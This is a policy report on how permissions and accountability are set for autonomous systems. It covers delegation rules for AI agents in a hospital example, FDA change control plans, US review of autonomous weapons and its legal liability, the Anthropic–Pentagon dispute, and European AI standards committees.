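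Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such combinations. They ask who the agent affects, what those people value, and how the agent could damage it. They then write rules about sequences of actions. For example, private details must not pass from the calendar into an email, and the agent must email every attendee after each change to an event. The hospital could write a similar rule that its agent must stop the infusion and message a nurse whenever a patient's breathing falls below a set rate.

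Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in a formal model, a mathematical description of the agent and its tools. A program searched every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. The result is strong for the model, but it depends on correct labels. If someone labels the medical appointment as public, the agent can send the email without breaking any rule. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

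Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define the "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. If A is the set of all actions available to the agent, the envelope D is:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

An action a is in the envelope only if it fits the task (σ), rests on acceptable evidence (ε), follows a permitted procedure (π) and falls within the authority the institution has given the agent (ι). For example, an agent that rebooks business trips might have to use flight data less than 15 minutes old and ask before booking anything international. In the hospital, a dose increase based on a three-hour-old chart entry would not rest on acceptable evidence.

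Ten rises in a row could pass all four tests one at a time. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover cumulative risk or a division of duties. A company might allow someone to draft one payment and approve another, but not to draft and approve the same one. For the infusion, if x₁, x₂ and so on are the day's changes as fractions of the current rate, the condition could be that after every change:

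(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + xₖ) ≤ 1.2

This formula sets the same 20% ceiling, assuming that the day starts at the prescribed rate. It adds nothing medically, but software can check it, and a reviewer can see from it which rate the percentages refer to.

When a test needs judgement, software can only estimate whether an action passes. Armesto and Kolb would require more confidence for more serious actions. High confidence in each step can still be misleading about the whole sequence. If each of ten steps independently has a 99% chance of being permissible, the chance that all ten are is only about 90%.

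Their framework is a proposal with no results from a deployed system. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners and worked through two examples, but they have not tested their tiers in practice either. By contrast, according to Zheng and colleagues, ExxonMobil has two systems in use that it deliberately holds one level below what they could do. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data under supervision, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The other advises oil-field engineers and cannot act on equipment. Zheng and colleagues say these cases demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively. The cases do show that a large company can apply it, but Zheng and colleagues report no error rates and no comparison with other ways of setting permissions.

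### Safety cases and independent assessment

Hospital staff could complete all this work and still disagree about whether the agent belongs on the ward. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The hospital might argue that its agent is safe enough to adjust two named drugs on one surgical ward with at least three nurses on duty. That claim would rest on narrower ones, for example that the dose cannot exceed the ceiling and that a nurse answers every urgent message within five minutes. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer who accepts the tests of the pump can still ask what happens when two patients deteriorate at once.

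UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires developers to write a safety case and have it independently assessed. The assessor may work for the same company if they are separate enough from the people who built the product. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the assessment depends largely on whether the argument in the safety case is complete and supported by the evidence. Developers must also choose measurements that would show whether their claims still hold once the product is in use. For the hospital, that would mean measuring how quickly nurses answer the agent's messages.

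An assessor employed by the developer may be reluctant to reject its product. This concern also arose when Boeing employees did part of the 737 MAX's certification on behalf of the US regulator. Outside assessors can also fail. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and that the firm acting as independent adviser had signed off on the work without reading the reports.

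Outside assessment of AI agents seems uncommon. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 deployed agents, of which 25 disclosed no internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing. Some developers may have run evaluations without publishing them, but a hospital choosing a supplier cannot take those evaluations into account unless it has seen them.

### When the surroundings or the model change

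A review covers the system and its surroundings as they were at the time. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ships' movement triggered the devices, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Something similar could happen at the hospital if a new records system showed when a nurse filed a chart entry instead of when the nurse examined the patient. The agent would still follow a rule against using entries more than fifteen minutes old, but the rule would no longer protect patients, because a recent entry could describe an older examination.

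After every model upgrade, Arora and colleagues propose that the hospital retest whether the agent stays within its tiers and hands cases to people when it should. They do not consider accuracy tests sufficient. A new model could be better at estimating pain but worse at referring cases to people.

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can have some future changes reviewed in advance, under a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a version from December 2024. In the plan's three parts, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them and what results they must achieve, and assesses their benefits and risks.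 The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes later without applying again.

Such a plan is in effect a list of permitted actions for the manufacturer. In its 2024 draft guidance for medical devices in general, quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, the FDA asks for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". According to the FDA's December 2024 text, if a manufacturer departs from its plan, it would generally be illegal to sell the device, and the agency could seize it or seek a court order.

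*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The maker updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The updated software had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease in patients who have it and ruling it out in those who do not. The maker also had to check that the new version performed no worse than the old one in particular groups of patients.

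Only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised by the FDA in 2024 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Plans are optional, according to FDA slides. The agency authorised most of those devices before it finalised its guidance on plans that December, so the share may have risen since. An international forum of medical device regulators has also finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

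More than half of the 28 devices were for radiology, and software that interprets a scan poses different risks from an agent that changes a dose. A plan also requires the maker to know roughly what will change. A company that builds its agent on another firm's model can specify tests for the next version but cannot describe in advance how that version will behave.

The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate such products. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), under the paper's approach the FDA would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The hospital's agent would rank high on both measures. The Chamber, whose members include device makers,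 supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

### Records for a later inquiry

If a patient is harmed, tamper-proof logs like ExxonMobil's would help investigators establish what the agent did, but not why anyone had allowed it. For each permission, they would need to know who proposed it and for what purpose, which alternatives the team rejected and why, who approved it, and what evidence that person had seen. They would also need the versions of the model and the list of permitted actions that were in force at the time.

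The record might show that a supplier proposed the 10% limit and a pharmacist preferred 5%. It might also show that the ward rejected 5% because it would mean too many adjustments, and that a named manager approved 10% after seeing tests of single rises. The test detail could matter most, because it would show that nobody had given the manager evidence about repeated rises.

Some of this information would come from the reviews. In STPA, analysts link each unsafe action to a hazard and write down their assumptions, so an investigator can trace why a limit exists. Arora and colleagues add an "Agency Justification Record", in which a team explains, before it chooses a design, why something simpler than an agent would not be enough. The team must also set a target, which for the discharge agent is to reduce delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients. Setting the target in advance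 makes it harder for the team to invent a justification afterwards.

Arora and colleagues would also reject an agent if a fixed procedure already works well enough or if the agent's actions are irreversible or high-stakes. The pain-relief agent might well fail that test, since nobody can take back a dose. If the hospital went ahead anyway, investigators would ask early on for a record of why. Arora and colleagues' sample records do not name the people who proposed or approved anything, so the hospital would have to add those names. Arora and colleagues also expect teams to keep updating the record, so the hospital must save every earlier version.

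A team that uses a language model to help with its hazard analysis needs records of that work too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and identifies hazards such as unlogged calls to the model, documents attributed to different versions of the model without anyone noticing, and reports issued with unresolved errors. Any of these could prevent an inquiry from establishing whether a person or a model had judged an action safe.

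The hospital's lawyers may prefer to keep fewer records, because a note that a pharmacist suggested 5% could help an injured patient sue. The note would also protect the pharmacist.

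## How do armed forces review what an autonomous weapon may attack?

Most states have a treaty duty to check whether a new weapon is legal before they use it, a process lawyers call a weapons review. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

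Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. They also ask whether soldiers can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. In its commentary on the protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets the duty to review as covering the normal use the state expects at the time of the review, not every possible misuse.

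The United States, Israel, Iran and India have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Some lawyers argue that every state must review its weapons, because a state cannot avoid using illegal weapons without knowing which ones are illegal. Others doubt that this creates a binding duty to review. Compliance is poor even among the states bound by the protocol. Researchers have usually put the number of states known to have a formal review procedure at around twenty.

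Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish a review or even to reveal that it held one. Governments have reasons to keep reviews secret, since a review describes what a weapon can do and where it fails. But secrecy means reviewers usually explain themselves only to their own ministry, and a court or parliament that wants to question them may not know the review exists.

### Why one approval may not be enough

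An army might buy a drone to circle over an area and attack military lorries, using a target profile that describes their shape and heat. In trials, the drone matches 95% of military lorries and wrongly matches 1% of civilian ones. Over a stretch of desert with 50 of each, it would match about 48 military lorries and probably no more than one civilian lorry. Over a road into a city, with 50 military lorries and 5,000 civilian ones, it would still match about 48 military lorries, but also about 50 civilian ones. More than half of its targets would be civilian, although nobody had changed the weapon. To bring that share down to 5%, the rate of false matches would have to fall to one in 2,000 civilian lorries, a twentieth of the rate in the trials.

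Time matters for the same reason. A drone that circles for twelve hours meets more traffic than one that circles for twenty minutes, and the commander's information about the road gets older, much as the pain-relief agent's chart did. A profile based on the signal of an air-defence radar carries less risk than one based on the shape of a lorry, because few civilians own such a radar. Even a good profile describes only what an object looks like or emits, but the law also depends on what people are doing with it. For example, a military lorry full of wounded soldiers may match the profile perfectly even though the law protects the wounded.

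Engineers might supply the target profile with the drone, an intelligence unit might add vehicle types a year later, and the commander might choose the area and hours on the morning of the attack. A lawyer who reviewed the drone before the army bought it would not have seen the later choices. The lawyer could limit approval to stated targets, places and durations, or the army could repeat the review whenever one of these changed, and American policy does some of both.

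### How the United States approves an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012. The current public text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the policy neither banned such weapons nor required a "human in the loop", and it still does neither. The policy does require that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, says this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

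A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The lorry drone looks for a type of vehicle, so it is autonomous. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original policy, calls this distinction the most significant clarification in the new text.

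An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials at each of two stages, unless an exemption applies:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must approve** | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
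| **What they check about targets** | The design can keep attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and the way it selects targets accounts for risks to everything else | Tests under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, have assessed how it performs, and someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use |
| **Legal review** | Preliminary | Complete |

Pentagon policy requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within its limits to stop or ask the operator before continuing. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon with no limits on time and place. But the policy sets no maximum for either. It requires limits that fit what commanders and operators intend, so a commander who intends to cover a whole province could comply.

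The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second is weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. The third is similar weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, and the fourth is weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. Exempt weapons may not choose people as targets by themselves, and they still need a legal review. The policy does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

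Scharre notes that the 2023 text widened the exemptions. It dropped the requirement that people be located with a supervised defensive weapon so that they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles also does not require the attack to be sudden or massed.

The first exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the military fields some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous, based only on doctrine and policy. Scharre reads the 2023 text as requiring a review of any weapon with an autonomous mode. But the text refers to modes in which the weapon is "intended to function" autonomously, which could allow the practice Tan describes. Under that practice, a written instruction keeps the weapon out of the senior review,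 much as a line in a prompt might be all that keeps a software agent from making a payment.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Any one of the four officials who approve weapons can request a waiver, whereas the old wording appeared to require a joint request. The policy doesn't define urgency or set a time limit on waivers. Scharre calls the clause an escape from the approval process, which is true of the senior review. But the clause doesn't waive the legal review that another part of the policy requires the military services to carry out.

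An approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the original approval no longer covers them. If the officials had approved the lorry drone for desert convoys, using it on the city road should count as such a change. But somebody has to recognise that, and the policy doesn't say how large a change must be to count as substantial. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs a review, but only when a service or agency asks.

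Testers must also show that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, since people could die if a correction is slow. But quick reprogramming also makes it easier for a series of seemingly minor updates to move the weapon away from what the officials approved. Judging each update on its own would be similar to the hospital committee's mistake of picturing a single 10% rise.

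Outsiders can't easily judge how well these reviews work. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for that review, or any that did had received a waiver. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for more openness and for clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs a review. The 2023 text requires officials to document a decision that a weapon is exempt, but they can keep that document secret too.

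### Pressure to approve faster

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy within 90 days and to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego objected that a rushed revision could weaken the safeguards and lead to civilian deaths and friendly fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had anyone dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

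The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the one to rely on. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the existing review into law. According to Liang, the bill would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and require the Pentagon to track failures and near misses. These records would give investigators much of what they need after a strike. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate bill would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to establish that autonomous weapons work as expected, but Liang reports that the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

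The Pentagon is reorganising who buys and runs these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, with "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of robotic weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

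The new command could leave a gap in the review. The 2023 policy makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for senior approval and arranging their legal reviews. The new command was created in 2026 and is not on that list. Its weapons would still need approval, because the policy covers the whole department, but nobody at the command would have an express duty to ask for it. A one-sentence revision to the policy could fix this.

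Weapons that shoot down drones were the first to get faster approval. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September memo in which Hegseth told reviewers to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. Under a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The task force's legal adviser now passes completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel.

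Many of these weapons probably need no senior review, since they defend bases against equipment and an operator supervises them. The pressure therefore falls on the remaining legal and safety reviews. Delay is a risk when hostile drones are overhead, and it is fair to make reviewers explain it. But reviewers now have to report a risk when they refuse a weapon, and don't have to when they approve a dangerous one. Over time, this is likely to lead to more approvals, including some bad ones.

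### Who can answer for an unlawful strike

Suppose the lorry drone destroys a line of civilian lorries on the city road while staying within its target profile, area and permitted hours.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, convicting the commander who launched an autonomous weapon would require proof that the commander meant to attack civilians, or launched the attack knowing that it would cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. Knowledge includes being aware that something will happen in the ordinary course of events. Judges have generally taken this to exclude recklessness, which means knowingly running a serious risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, so the threshold depends partly on the court.

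Commanders can also be guilty of failing to control their forces. A prosecutor must show that subordinates committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known about it, and that the commander failed to prevent or punish it. Proving that a commander should have known is much easier than proving intent. But a drone cannot commit a crime, and if the crew who launched it also lacked intent, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. National military law can cover lesser faults. An American officer, for example, can be guilty of dereliction of duty through neglect, although that is a much less serious offence than a war crime.

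A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, regardless of which individual was at fault. A claimant must show that the strike is attributable to the state and that it broke a rule of international law, such as the duty to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The claimant generally does not have to prove that any particular person intended the harm. A party to Additional Protocol I that never reviewed the drone has also broken Article 36, even if the drone never fires. It is difficult to find a court that can hear the claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and immunity usually prevents victims from suing a foreign state in their own courts. American law excludes claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime. Governments sometimes make voluntary payments without admitting fault, which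 helps the families but does not explain the target profile.

A reviewer who approved the drone carelessly has probably committed no international crime. To convict the reviewer as an accomplice under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would have to show that the reviewer helped for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Other tribunals have required only that the accomplice knew the help would assist the crime. A reviewer who had approved the drone for use in the desert would have a good defence under either standard. Dismissal or professional discipline is more realistic, if anyone outside the ministry sees the review. The American system at least requires named office-holders to approve a weapon, so a congressional committee could identify whom to question.

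It is even harder to hold the programmer who wrote the target profile criminally responsible. A programmer who deliberately added ambulances could be guilty of a war crime, but programmers more often choose a threshold that allows a certain rate of mistakes, years before any war. The programmer of the lorry drone knew that it wrongly matched 1% of civilian lorries but not that anyone would send it over a road with 5,000 of them. The commander knew about the traffic but may never have seen the error rate. Anyone who knew both facts would have been practically certain that civilians would die, and a court might have found that this person had the knowledge needed for a conviction. The necessary facts were available, but neither person had put them together. This differs from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a fully autonomous weapon does.

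A practical remedy would be to record the error rate in the review and require the army to give it to every commander who uses the weapon, with an estimate of what it means for the area where they will use it. Commanders could then no longer credibly claim ignorance of the error rate. The 2023 policy partly addresses this by requiring training that lets commanders understand a weapon's limitations in realistic conditions.

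### When the government approved the design

Victims might sue the company that made the weapon, but in the United States the government contractor defence often blocks such lawsuits. The defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided five to four in 1988. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned inside the aircraft. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded $725,000.

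The Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the manufacturer must have warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The court reasoned that the government should decide how to trade off safety against combat performance in military designs. If juries could hold manufacturers liable for those decisions, the government would pay for it through higher prices.

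The lorry drone's maker would be in a strong position if the Pentagon had approved the profile in detail and knew about the 1% error rate. Its position would be weaker if officials had only asked for a drone that finds lorries and left the rest to the maker's engineers. A profile that a model learned from training data may also be hard to call a precise specification, since nobody wrote down what the model would match. Makers have a reason to disclose known weaknesses, because under the third condition they lose their protection if they hide them.

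Foreign victims of combat face a further obstacle. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the companies that made the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed both sets of claims, holding that the rule protecting the government from suits over wartime combat also protected the companies. A company can therefore escape liability for a strike even if it does not meet the conditions in *Boyle*.

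### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set its own limits. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use". Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

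The case for the Pentagon is that decisions about force belong to the government because it answers to Congress, the courts and voters, while a company does not answer to them for how a war is fought. A company's restrictions might also obstruct a lawful operation. The government argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Anthropic's case rests partly on a seller's ordinary freedom to refuse a job. A developer also knows its model's weaknesses better than a buyer does. How much reassurance "any lawful use" offers depends on the process for deciding what is lawful. For autonomous weapons, much of that process is secret, and the administration has ordered a rewrite of the main policy. Anthropic wanted to rule out a whole category of action, not to choose targets. That is a narrower power than the Pentagon's complaint implies, though a company that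 controlled much of the market could still use it to constrain a government considerably.

Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

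Neither ruling settles who should decide what an autonomous weapon may do. But the dispute and *Boyle* together give suppliers an incentive to build what the Pentagon asks for even when they see a danger in it. A supplier that warns the Pentagon and then builds the weapon as requested has gone some way towards protecting itself from lawsuits, while one that gives the same warning and refuses risks losing its government business.

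### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military identify targets in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November, so nobody outside the government could say who put the school on a target list, what they knew, or whether AI was involved.

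The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons would probably not have helped, because their definition of a weapon does not cover a system that recommends targets for people to approve. Yet those recommendations can determine what gets attacked, especially if people have little time to review them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene. In April, the Pentagon had approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

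If outdated intelligence does turn out to be the cause, the most useful questions for investigators will be whether any rule limited how old an image or database entry could be before someone had to recheck it, and who was responsible for writing it.

### Limits on targets at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019, they endorsed guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principle doesn't specify which humans, so a state could follow it while blaming only the commander and never questioning whoever wrote the target profile.

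In 2023, the expert group running the talks agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage, along with the duration, geographical area and scale of its operation. These limits would have mattered on the city road. But each state decides for itself when they are necessary, and the group's conclusions are not a treaty.

The group then received a mandate to draw up elements of a possible international instrument and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Any new treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and several leading military powers have not accepted even Article 36.

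## Do standards bodies answer for the limits they write?

Governments negotiate limits on weapons themselves at the UN, but for most civilian products they leave much of the detail to committees of experts, many of whom work for the companies that make the products. These committees write technical standards for how to design, test or manage something, and answer to few people for the results. A competitor shut out of a market can sue, and the European Commission can reject a standard it asked for. But someone injured by a product that met a standard usually has to pursue the company that made or used it.

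### How a committee's text becomes a limit

If the makers of infusion pumps want a common rule for how outside software may control a pump, one of them proposes the project to a standards body, usually a private non-profit organisation that runs committees and publishes their work. If the members agree, a small group of experts writes a draft. Someone might suggest that pumps should reject any change above 10%, perhaps because their employer's pump already does. The group argues about the figure, the body invites comments, and its members vote.

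Committees aim for consensus. The usual international definition is general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group, so a chair has some freedom to decide which objections count. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies in the United States, also looks for balance, which for safety standards usually means that no single interest group holds more than a third of the seats on the voting committee. In Europe, experts write the drafts but national standards bodies vote on them, and larger countries' votes carry more weight.

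Employers generally pay for their experts' time and travel, companies pay membership fees to national bodies, and most standards bodies sell the finished documents. The work therefore falls to people whose employers can spare them. One officer on a national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed its work and at most five wrote the standards, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU.

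Most standards are voluntary, but the 10% rule could still become hard to avoid. Hospitals might require it in purchasing contracts, a regulator might write it into law, or a lawyer might use it in court after an accident as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. If the committee also barred outside software from stopping a pump, every hospital's agent could end up unable to stop an infusion.

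### Standards for the AI Act

Since 1985, the EU has often limited its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act follows this pattern. For example, it requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks to an acceptable level but does not define that level. The provider can work out that level itself or follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

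If the European Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system meeting the standard complies with the law. The Commission noted in its request for the AI standards that this presumption applies only to the legal requirements a standard covers. Most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, so the standard may be the most detailed test their systems ever undergo.

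The committee writing these standards is JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations, set it up in June 2021. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. A new request extended the deadline to August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the European Union. Only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared by 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

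CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard EN 18286 on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. The published documents include one on the skills of professional AI ethicists. But so far only EN 18286 gives a company the presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

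EN 18286 covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard is not specific to any sector. A firm selling the hospital's pain-relief agent could use it to organise how staff choose, test and approve a dose limit, but a standard for every sector can't establish whether 10% is safe. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards organisations' focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". If a patient received an overdose, the firm could say that it had followed the procedure and the committee that it had never chosen the limit.

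JTC 21 might have adopted a weaker text, ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. An expert who sat on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed for Europe to use it. In that standard, risk means risk to the organisation, so a supplier could treat an overdose as a possible lawsuit and weigh it against profit. The Commission concluded that the text did not suit the AI Act, which concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Corporate Europe Observatory rightly presents it as an example of corporate influence, although the companies did not get the standard adopted.

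CEN and CENELEC have since shortened the process. Normally, a draft goes to a public enquiry and then to a formal vote of the national members. Under *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the members can skip the formal vote if the enquiry's outcome is positive, and the committee then deals with comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary. The change weakens the one stage at which any outsider can demand a response. If a nurses' association spotted a dangerous omission, the committee might publish the draft unchanged and consider the objection only afterwards.

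### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, and its secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one. The group therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | 54 | 38% |
| **Consultancies** | 24 | 17% |
| **Academia and think tanks** | 23 | 16% |
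| **Civil society** | 13 | 9% |
| **Others** | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, and nearly a quarter from American ones. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

In January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It said more than 200 experts were registered. In February 2026, the Commission gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

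Both counts could be right. Consultants may have been counted as independents in the questionnaire, and without them, companies make up only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. Consultants also have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work, so they may be overrepresented among the experts on LinkedIn. If there were exactly 200 experts and none of the missing 57 worked for a company or consultancy, the combined share of those two groups would fall from 55% to 39%. The questionnaire's results are on a platform for committee members, so the public cannot check how respondents were classified.

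Headcounts also understate the companies' influence. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then discovering that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but a delegation leader can do a lot to shape it. In the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and in the British one, two of the 89 came from civil society.

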